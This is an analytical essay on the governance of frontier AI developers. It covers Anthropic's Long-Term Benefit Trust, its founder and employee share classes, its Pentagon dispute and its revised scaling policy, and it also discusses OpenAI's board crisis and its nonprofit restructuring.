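Anthropic's argument for the trust starts with externalities, the harms and benefits that a transaction brings to people who had no part in it. A hospital that buys Claude can bargain over the price and complain if the product fails, but another hospital, whose computers go down in an attack that criminals planned with Claude's help, has no contract and nobody to bargain with. Shareholder control works tolerably well while such harms are small. Anthropic expected AI's externalities to be larger than any before, and thought that laws had not caught up with AI as they had with other dangerous industries.

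Anthropic also addressed the accountability of its directors, who answer only to shareholders even in a public benefit corporation. It described the trust as "a different kind of stockholder." Trustees who owned no part of the company could remove a director who ignored a catastrophic risk in order to launch a model first.

Anthropic wrote that profit and public benefit seldom conflict in daily business, and it did not expect the trust to intervene in ordinary commercial strategy. The trustees' role was to deal with extreme events. They might, for example, make sure that the company's leaders had a reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks, or to protect those models from theft by a foreign government.

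Anthropic also called the trust an experiment that it wasn't ready to recommend to others. A company that only wanted to look good would probably have sounded more like Altman in his Senate testimony that May. But the modesty also helped Anthropic, which used the trust's experimental nature to justify letting shareholders change it.

The lawyers, Morley and colleagues, similarly write that the founders wanted to commit the company to safety while still earning profits for investors, and saw the trust as a "modest experiment." Both accounts present shareholders and a lack of laws as the danger. Neither suggests that the founders' own commitment might weaken, though a trust that elected most of the board would also constrain them.

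### How the trust works

The trustees' main power is to elect and remove directors. Anthropic's board had five seats in 2023, and the trust's Class T shares let the trustees fill one at first, then two and finally three, as time passed or the company raised set amounts of money. Anthropic promised them a majority within four years. It argued that a young company works best with few people to consult, and that a gradual start would leave time to correct mistakes.

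The 2023 accounts do not mention any power for the trustees to veto a product. The trustees are entitled to advance notice of certain major actions, including, according to loops, the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. Trustees who objected would have to persuade their directors to stop the deal, or replace those directors before it went through.

The trustees can also ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse if it needs to protect confidential customer information or if the expense would clearly be unreasonable. A trustee worried about a model could therefore ask for its test results, and Anthropic would need a fairly good reason to withhold them.

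Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then, the trustees have elected their own successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. They serve one-year terms so that their colleagues regularly reconsider them, though this makes it easier to drop a stubborn trustee as well as a lazy one.

A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue a neglectful trustee, so Delaware law lets the founding document specify who may enforce the trust. Anthropic's document gives this power to the company itself and to groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough, but not to members of the public, whom the trustees are supposed to protect.

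Morley and colleagues describe three ways to change the trust's powers.

- The trustees and the shareholders can agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors can agree on one, but only until the trustees gain the power to elect most of the board. After that, the trustees could have rewritten their own powers with directors they had chosen.
- A supermajority of shareholders can act without the trustees, and the required supermajority grows as the trust's power does.

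Anthropic disclosed this last route in 2023 but not the percentages, which determine how many votes could save the trust. It would take more than a third of the votes if the threshold were two-thirds, but only a little over a tenth if it were 90 percent.

### Too weak or too strong

Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote the blog AI Lab Watch, argued in 2024 that the trust might be powerless because shareholders could remove the trustees' powers. Without knowing the percentages of shares required, outsiders could not tell how easily shareholders could do this, and he thought a few large investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might hold much of what was needed. Shareholders might never have to act, because trustees who expected to lose their powers after an unpopular decision could avoid making it.

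He also drew a conclusion from the secrecy. Publishing strong terms would have cost Anthropic very little and improved its reputation, so the terms were probably weak. This is a reasonable inference but not a powerful one, because private companies keep most of their agreements to themselves. Suppose 90 percent of companies with a weak trust would hide its terms, and so would 60 percent of those with a strong one. Someone who began with even odds should then put the chance that the terms are weak at

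0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 60 percent.

Stein-Perlman did not want the trustees to be all-powerful, and he accepted that somebody might need to step in if the trust collapsed or did something illegitimate. He suggested that Anthropic at least let an auditor read the agreement and publish an opinion. The agreement was still private more than two years later.

By then loops had read Anthropic's public certificate of incorporation and found no provision that let shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trustees' consent. The override therefore had to be in the unpublished trust agreement. The trust also seemed to be a party to a private voting agreement, which might have limited its choice of directors.

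On October 22, 2026, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust as opaque. Four days later, Anthropic filed for its stock market listing. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company attached the trust agreement and the founders' agreement to its registration statement, so the trust agreement is now public.

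Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who studied the few companies with mission guardians, worries instead that such guardians can have too much power. He told Fortune that the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's could do whatever they wanted, however much it hurt Unilever, and "couldn't easily be removed." Anthropic's override addresses that complaint. An investor would want such a clause, and a sincere founder might too, since he couldn't know in 2023 whether the trustees of 2030 would be wise.

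The most favorable legal account of the trust is still the one by the lawyers who drafted it. They explain well why a new arrangement needs some flexibility. But flexibility conflicts with durability, and they give no figures that would let a reader judge how much durability Anthropic gave up.

### Slow appointments and new trustees

Even a well-designed structure can fail if the people in charge of it don't use it. The trust was supposed to elect its first director in the autumn of 2023, according to a Vox report that AI Lab Watch cites. When Stein-Perlman wrote his post in 2024, Anthropic had not said whether the trust had done so. Jay Kreps, a software executive, took the seat that year.

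According to loops, by April 2026 the trust had also chosen Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis. That gave it four seats on what was now a seven-member board. Kreps resigned in May, and his seat was still empty on October 7. This left three directors chosen by the trust and three others: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and the investors' director, Yasmin Razavi. The trust was entitled to a majority of the board, but it left the seat empty for more than four months, during which the charter allowed Dario Amodei, as chief executive, to break ties unless he had a conflict of interest.

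The founders can't fill the trust's seats, so the vacancy is better evidence of how active the trustees are than of the founders' motives. It also shows that a nominal majority guarantees little.

The trustees have changed even more than the directors. The first five included Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center and the only one known for technical research on AI safety. The others were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures, and Kanika Bahl and Neil Buddy Shah, who both ran organizations that work on health and poverty. By October 2026, only Shah, the chair, remained from this group, and one seat was empty. The other trustees were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

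Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. Anthropic could reply that its 2023 argument was not only about rogue machines, since it listed economic disruption and national security among AI's effects on outsiders. Bernanke and Fontaine are well suited to those subjects. When Anthropic announced the earlier appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, Shah explained that the trust needed leaders who understood AI's role in geopolitical competition.

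The reply is only half convincing. Anthropic's own example of the trustees' work was ensuring that its leaders carefully evaluated models for catastrophic risks. Trustees can hire experts, and Stubbs certainly knows how to read a scientific result. But a trustee who has spent years studying how AI systems deceive their testers would more easily notice when a reassuring report left something out.

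Cuéllar left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The rule against trustees having a financial interest in Anthropic while they serve did not prevent this move. A trustee who hopes for such a job has a reason not to annoy the people who could offer it. One case doesn't establish that Cuéllar or anyone else thought this way, but a ban on working for the company for some years after leaving the trust would remove the doubt.

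### The founders' and employees' shares

The listing left the trust's special share in place and added two new kinds of voting stock around it.

| | September 2023 | After the November 2026 listing |
|---|---|---|
| Directors the trust may elect | One of five, rising to three | Four of seven |
| Who elects the others | Other shareholders | In practice, the founders |
| Who can overrule the trustees | A large supermajority of shareholders | Founders and employees together, according to Mowshowitz |
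| Trust agreement | Private | Public |

The founders' 50.1 percent of the general vote comes from a single Class F share, which belongs to a company that all seven of them own. The share carries no right to profit, and issuing more stock can't dilute it. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that if the founders can't reach a majority on how to vote, the share's votes follow those of the ordinary Class A shareholders. The share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

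Anthropic's arrangement is more careful than the one Musk wanted at OpenAI in 2017, because no single founder controls the share. But Rijo found that two charities that own Anthropic stock have irrevocably given Dario Amodei their votes, so he has some power of his own.

The founders hold a much larger share of Anthropic's votes than of its equity. Lichtenberg puts each founder's holding at about 240 million shares, which would give the seven of them roughly a tenth of the company combined. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake. If all seven do, they will own about 2 percent of the company and still have 50.1 percent of the general vote.

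A founder who has given away most of his shares has less to gain from a reckless product, although at the offering price he would still have about $4 billion. Without the special share, he would also lose votes with every gift, which might discourage him from giving. But someone with half the votes and a fiftieth of the value bears very little of the loss if he runs the company badly.

Class E shares go to employees other than the founders. They carry no right to profit, and a holder who joins a competitor loses them. Anthropic states on the cover of its registration statement that holders can vote these shares only on "certain limited matters." Popular AI (2026) describes those matters as specified protections in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*.

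The founders' half of the general vote would not be enough by itself to overrule the trust, because it does not extend to the seats that the trust fills. Employees presumably take part in the override that Mowshowitz reports through their Class E votes, so an override would in effect need their support as well as the founders'.

How well that protects the trust depends on the employees. If OpenAI's employees had held such a vote in November 2023, they could have brought Altman back without threatening to leave. Anthropic's staff might side with a popular chief executive just as quickly. They might also refuse to help founders who wanted to weaken the trust for profit, since many joined because of the company's position on safety. An employee vote is a good safeguard against founders who have lost their staff's confidence, but it does little if the staff share the founders' mistake.

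The people Stein-Perlman worried about now have much less say over the override. Amazon and Google hold shares that generally carry no vote, and ordinary shareholders usually can't affect the result of a vote, as Anthropic warned them in the filing.

### Stewardship or founder control

In the filing, quoted in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic justifies the founders' share by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission." The company wants to be free to do what it thinks best for humanity when investors would prefer something else. According to The Information, Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before the listing.

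Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. Once their special share is gone, the board will divide into three groups whose members serve three-year terms, so shareholders can replace only some of the directors each year. This arrangement slows hostile takeovers, but most large American companies have dropped it. Anthropic has provided for someone outside the trust obtaining the trust's special share, in which case the directors would still have to follow the rules on public benefit.

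Critics see the same documents as a plan to keep power. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* says that the trust and the founders' votes both concentrate control at the top. According to Kahn, critics complained before the filing that public shareholders would have little say in the company's direction.

These critics can point out that the trust, which Anthropic introduced to make its directors more independent, has helped an executive take part in choosing them. Because the trust controls most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and excuses it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic uses the exemption to give its president, Daniela Amodei, a seat on its nominating committee.

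Founders can want extra votes without having a mission. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. A wish to stay in charge would explain most of what Anthropic's founders received.

Insulation from investors is a good reason for the founders to have a majority in general votes, but it doesn't explain why they should be able to overrule the trustees, who aren't investors. To justify that power, Anthropic has to argue that trustees can also go wrong and that founders and employees are the best people to correct them. This argument is respectable, and Fried's example supports it. But it assumes that the founders will remain the more trustworthy party, and a person who feared his own future temptation would doubt that.

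Anthropic has also come to describe the trust more boldly in public than in its legal documents. When Bernanke joined, Anthropic wrote that the trust provides "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI." Popular AI notes that in the registration statement, the company denies that the trustees have any authority over daily management or strategy. The two statements are compatible, because choosing the directors gives the trustees an indirect check on the company's products, but a reader of the press release would imagine a stronger one.

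Other disclosures have gone beyond what the law requires. Anthropic has promised to report publicly each year on its mission, and its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) closes with a commentary by the trust. The company still sets its own measures of success, but the commentary gives the trustees a place to object publicly.

### Secrecy, reversibility and timing

No explanation fits the trust's secrecy perfectly. Anthropic said almost nothing about the trust for two years after 2021, which counts against governance-washing and against any early wish to impress recruits or officials. From September 2023 it publicized the trust but kept the agreement private. Applicants couldn't find out how easily shareholders could abolish the trust, so it was a poor signal to the most careful of them. The strict terms were in the public certificate, while the terms for abolishing the trust were in a private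 document, as one would expect if the founders mainly wanted to look committed. But the founders had themselves announced that shareholders could abolish the trust, which they would have had little reason to do if that were their aim.

The original design's limits on reversal are decent evidence that the founders meant to bind themselves. In 2023 they could not abolish the trust by themselves, and the required supermajority was due to rise as the stakes did. Founders who wanted only to give their directors legal room would not have needed these limits. The 2026 terms are weaker evidence because, if Mowshowitz is right, the founders now need only their own employees' support to overrule the trustees.

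The timing supports the same conclusion. In 2021 Anthropic had no product and no American law to fear, and promising away a future majority of the board was a real concession. Directors chosen by the trust first held that majority in the spring of 2026. By August the company was preparing to give the founders extra votes. The approaching listing would bring in public shareholders, which adequately explains this sequence. It would be unfair to infer from the dates alone that the founders were reacting to the trustees.

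The arrangement looks most like the case Elster described, in which the people who write a constitution bind others. Outside investors are bound already, since they can't elect any director against the founders' wishes. The founders' successors will be bound more tightly than the founders are, because the founders' share will lapse while the trust's has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone. All seven were members of the company that received the Class F share, and five would have to leave that company before the trust could take over.

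## What developers did when the structure became costly

Anthropic's trustees have never publicly overruled its founders, so nobody knows how a serious disagreement between them would end. But in four cases between 2023 and 2026, people at OpenAI and Anthropic had to decide how much money, control or goodwill to give up for the mission. Those decisions are better evidence of their motives than promises they made when they had little to lose by keeping them.

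### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On Friday, November 17, 2023, four directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman from the board, and he quit the company. OpenAI's investors could not vote the directors out, so they looked for other ways to get Altman back. Mollman (2023), in *OpenAI investors are pushing for Sam Altman’s return*, reported that Microsoft, Thrive Capital and Tiger Global were among those working to reinstate him by Sunday. According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), some venture investors were also considering a lawsuit, and Microsoft promised to hire any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow Altman. The directors held out and appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear, to run the company.

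Then the staff published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* reports that about 500 people signed it initially. By the end of Monday, 747 of 770 had signed, or 97 percent, a slightly larger share than in Fan and Nguyen's count. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors, apologized for his part in the dismissal and signed too. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had opposed him left.

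The nonprofit's board legally controlled OpenAI but couldn't make anyone work there. In the earlier example of self-binding, the risk of losing half their researchers discouraged founders from breaking a safety rule. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, but their threat was against the directors responsible for the mission.

This seems to count against the signaling explanation. If the nonprofit had attracted people who wanted independent directors to be able to overrule a chief executive, we would expect more than 23 of them to have refused to sign. A defender of that explanation would answer that the staff believed they were protecting the mission. In their letter, they accused the directors of having "undermined our mission and company," and the directors had given them no example of anything dangerous that Altman had done. The threat to leave also carried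 little risk for the staff, because Microsoft had offered everyone a job and nobody would have to leave if the directors gave in. The letter is good evidence that the staff were loyal to Altman and to one another, but it doesn't show how they would have chosen between him and safety.

A later review suggests that the directors never faced that choice. OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's published summary, the previous directors dismissed Altman because they no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale found that they had the right to dismiss him, but that his conduct did not require it.

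OpenAI published only a summary, and its new board had good reason to want the matter closed, but the summary describes the old board's public statement of its reasons as accurate. Directors who can't trust what a chief executive tells them have no reliable way to use his word on safety, so a loss of trust can threaten the mission even if no particular product is dangerous.

The dismissal is evidence against governance-washing, since founders who wanted a board only for show would probably not have given it the power to dismiss them. A skeptic could reply that the directors used their power once, lost within days, and weren't trying to stop a dangerous product. WilmerHale also found that the directors hadn't expected to destabilize the company, so they didn't knowingly accept enormous harm to it when they voted. They did hold out over the weekend, after the harm had become obvious. That is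 some evidence that the founders had created a real restraint, but not that it could make the company give up profit for safety.

### OpenAI's attempt to leave its nonprofit

OpenAI's leaders next tried to remove the nonprofit's power altogether. Investors had made part of their funding conditional on a restructuring. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on October 9, 2024, after news of the plan broke, and OpenAI published the plan that December. Former employees, charities and Musk objected, and in May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

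The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes this reversal to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta. They probably deserve much of the credit, though officials like to claim it. OpenAI needed both of them not to object, and they could have gone to court if it had kept to its first plan.

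The final terms of October 2025 mix things that OpenAI had already done with things it would probably not have done unprompted.

| Matter | OpenAI's earlier arrangement or plan | Terms of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the company's directors | A plan to end the nonprofit's control | The nonprofit alone appoints them, and can remove them |
| Halting the release of a model | A power the safety committee already had | The committee keeps it and stays part of the nonprofit |
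| Safety decisions by the company's directors | The usual balancing of interests in a PBC | Directors may consider only the mission |
| Directors who sit only on the nonprofit's board | One of eight when the deal closed | At least two within a year |
| The nonprofit's financial stake | Shares in exchange for its control | 26 percent, in addition to control |

The nonprofit's control of the board is the clearest concession to the officials, because OpenAI had announced that the nonprofit would not control it. The rule on safety decisions is probably another. It forbids the company's directors to consider shareholders' financial interests when they decide about safety, which is much stricter than Delaware's ordinary law for public benefit corporations. OpenAI had offered the nonprofit shares from the start, so the officials mostly had to check that it received enough of them. Jennings hired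 an investment bank to help her check.

Stokel-Walker credits the power to halt releases to the agreement with California, but the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) says the safety committee "has and will continue to have" that power. The memorandum traces the committee's authority to a decision by the nonprofit's board on September 15, 2024, more than three weeks before Delaware opened its review. OpenAI therefore gave the committee its authority before the officials could demand it. This counts in the company's favor, although reports that it wanted to restructure were already circulating, and its leaders may have expected questions. The officials made the arrangement harder to undo. The committee must remain part of the nonprofit, its chair can't sit on the company's board, and OpenAI must notify California before materially changing the committee's authority.

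Under the memorandum, the nonprofit's directors can give up the special shares that let it appoint the company's board, though they must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control. Most of these directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, the expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Paul Christiano, a former trustee at Anthropic, joined the nonprofit's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. He and the safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, are the two separate directors that Delaware required.

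Two explanations predicted much of this. OpenAI's leaders tried to end the charity's control once investors had replaced its donors, as the donor explanation would suggest. They spent more than a year on the attempt and got only part of what they wanted, as self-binding would suggest.

The donor explanation accounts better than self-binding for who stopped the founders. Ulysses ordered his own crew to restrain him, but nothing in the founders' published correspondence suggests that they chose a charity so that an attorney general could restrain them. Someone who favors self-binding could answer that this hardly matters, because the founders signed a certificate that irrevocably dedicated OpenAI's property to its purpose and so accepted that a state official might enforce it.

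The timing also suggests temptation more than a new view of the danger. OpenAI justified its plan by its need for capital and did not claim to have found that advanced AI was safer than it had thought. Its leaders had learned that building AI cost far more than they had expected in 2015. But self-binding is supposed to withstand that kind of lesson, since the pressure to raise money was one of the founders' original worries.

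The struggle over OpenAI's nonprofit is strong evidence that the nonprofit affected the company's finances, but much weaker evidence that it affected what OpenAI built. A company wouldn't spend a year trying to escape a structure that had no effect, which also counts against governance-washing as an explanation. But a structure can cap investors' profits and make shares hard to sell without ever making a model safer. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, who opposed the restructuring, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory," because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of Altman doesn't refute him if it had nothing to do with safety.

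### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but the two then disagreed about how the military could use Claude. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that its models would not run fully autonomous weapons or carry out domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes.

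The quarrel became public in February 2026, when President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security and declared it a supply chain risk. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei refused to back down. The label allows the Pentagon to remove Claude from its systems and to bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. By June the department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026).

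The contract itself was a small sacrifice, since Anthropic later earned 85 times as much in a single quarter of 2026. But Amodei couldn't know in February how far the government would go. Suppose the company was worth $400 billion and he saw a 5 percent chance that the dispute would destroy a fifth of its value. The expected cost was then

0.05 × 0.2 × $400 billion = $4 billion,

or 20 times the value of the contract. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing still named the Pentagon among its risk factors that October, as Nolan reported.

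Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two different laws to designate it a supply chain risk. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found one of the designations illegal and called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform tasks the Pentagon considered authorized. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

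The majority's reasoning fits poorly with the theory that developers adopt a mission-bound structure to reassure officials. A researcher may trust a company more because it keeps to its principles when a powerful customer objects. The Pentagon distrusted Anthropic for the same reason, since a supplier with firm principles might refuse an order. A company that mainly wanted officials' goodwill would have accepted the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic may have cared about other officials, such as state legislators or a future administration, but it would have given up a remarkable amount to please them.

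It is harder to say whether the structure caused the refusal. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026), an article by Ofer Eldar of Berkeley and Mark Ørberg of Copenhagen Business School, argues that it contributed. In their view, Anthropic's business exists to carry out the mission, so its leaders have to judge a military contract by whether it serves safe AI. Since the recapitalization, OpenAI's business also earns money for a foundation that gives it away, starting with $25 billion for health, disease research and protection against AI's risks. OpenAI's directors can therefore defend a military contract as income for charity. Anthropic's leaders lack that defense because its trust has no claim on the company's profits.

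This difference is real, but it is a weak explanation of the refusal. The trustees can't veto a contract, and the directors they chose did not yet have a majority in February 2026. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation also mattered little, because an ordinary corporation's board can turn down a customer too. In 2018 Google, which has no mission-bound structure, decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage after thousands of its employees protested. Eldar and Ørberg also acknowledge that OpenAI negotiated over safety limits with the Pentagon.

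The founders' own convictions are a simpler explanation. Amodei was the public face of the refusal, and he could have accepted the Pentagon's terms without breaking any rule in Anthropic's charter. The company's structure doesn't explain why he wanted to refuse, but it may have protected his freedom to do so. At an ordinary startup, investors might have held enough board seats to overrule him, whereas at Anthropic they chose one director.

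The refusal also supports the signaling explanation, because almost everyone at Anthropic must have known about the sacrifice. Researchers who had joined because of the company's principles might have left if it had given in. We therefore can't tell from the refusal whether a founder would have refused even in secret or was also thinking of his employees.

### The revised scaling policy

Also in February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its best-known safety promise, which was to pause development if required safeguards weren't ready. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, which set out what the company would do as its models became more dangerous. If a model could help make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to have certain safeguards in place before releasing it. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, dropped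 the promise.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company kept all its existing safeguards. But it had also committed to adopting stronger protection against hackers working for governments at a later stage, and it turned that commitment into a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic added a public list of safety goals, which it calls nonbinding, and promised to report on its models' risks every three to six months.

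Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change.

- Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which was too much to call them safe and too little to prove them dangerous.
- The federal government had lost interest in safety rules, so Anthropic could no longer expect a law to hold its rivals to the same standard.
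- A single company might find the strictest safeguards impossible. Researchers at RAND had concluded that nobody could yet meet the highest security standard.

The underlying argument is that a pause does little good if competitors carry on. This would persuade even a founder who felt no temptation. In the earlier example, a product earned 10 and caused harm of 12, so founders who gave the harm its full weight would hold it back. Suppose there is a probability *p* that a rival will cause the same harm anyway. Holding back then prevents an expected harm of only 12 × (1 − *p*), which is worth the sacrifice if

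12 × (1 − *p*) > 10, or *p* < 1/6.

If the founders think a rival is more than about 17 percent likely to go ahead, they should release the product. The old promise would have made them pause regardless. Williams and Freund add that the promise gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, because doing so could trigger a very costly pause.

A weakness of this argument is that a pause may itself lower the probability *p* by persuading governments and competitors that the danger is serious. Williams and Freund think that stopping would have been a credible warning, and that a report admitting high risk while defending a release won't attract the same attention. They also think that Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation if it believes that only collective action can work. Even so, they are fairly positive about the new policy because they prefer an honest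 account of a company's limits to a promise it wouldn't keep.

Anthropic retained some conditional promises. If it has a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as long as it needs to show that the risk is contained. It will also delay to match its competitors' precautions if all those with such models can show that their models are safe. This resembles the promise in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing with a careful rival, and has the same defect, which is that the company itself decides whether the conditions apply.

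The rules for changing the policy are much looser than those for changing the trust. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a change, and the board approves it "in consultation with" the trust. The change doesn't need the trustees' agreement or a shareholder vote. By the end of May, Anthropic had issued three more versions of the policy.

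The trustees did gain a say over products. If Anthropic wants to go ahead with a model largely because rivals pose similar dangers anyway, both the board and the trust must approve the report that justifies the decision. Anthropic never mentioned such a power in its 2023 accounts of the trust. But the power comes from the same voluntary policy, so the board could remove it after consulting the trustees.

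This case weakens the self-binding explanation more than any of the others. Anthropic's leaders put their most concrete safety promise in a document they could rewrite themselves, and they rewrote it as the promise was becoming harder to keep. Semafor quotes an insider who contrasted the new approach with "tying [ourselves] to the mast." Some critics say that employees had described the old policy to them in those terms, and that people took jobs because of it. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous.

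Anthropic's defenders can point out that the policy was never unconditional. The first version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second widened this exception to cover any rival that was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund accept this point but think Anthropic let people believe the promise was firmer than it was. A company that benefits from such a misunderstanding and doesn't correct it has done some of what critics mean by governance-washing, even if its leaders didn't intend to deceive anyone.

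The way Anthropic made the change counts in its favor. It announced the new policy, published its reasons and admitted what had failed, while xAI gave up its benefit status without announcing it. Anthropic also wrote that it had not yet had to stop while others went ahead, as it had feared, so it changed the rule before the rule forced a pause. Its leaders could have reconsidered calmly, before they were under the greatest pressure, or they could equally have seen an expensive pause coming and wanted to avoid breaking their word.

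Amodei and his colleagues refused the Pentagon's terms and dropped the promise to pause in the same month, under the same charter and trust. The structure therefore can't explain why they were firm in one case and flexible in the other, and neither can their argument about competitors. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that stopping the training of new models "wouldn't actually help anyone," according to Futurism. They could have said the same about refusing the Pentagon, which had other suppliers and soon turned to them.

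Anthropic's leaders may think it wrong to help with mass surveillance even if others do, but see a pause only as a way to make the world safer. Or they may have compared what they stood to lose. Losing the Pentagon's business was unpleasant, but a long pause could have ended Anthropic's place among the leading developers. The second explanation fits the earlier calculation about self-binding, in which a safeguard works only when the stakes are low.
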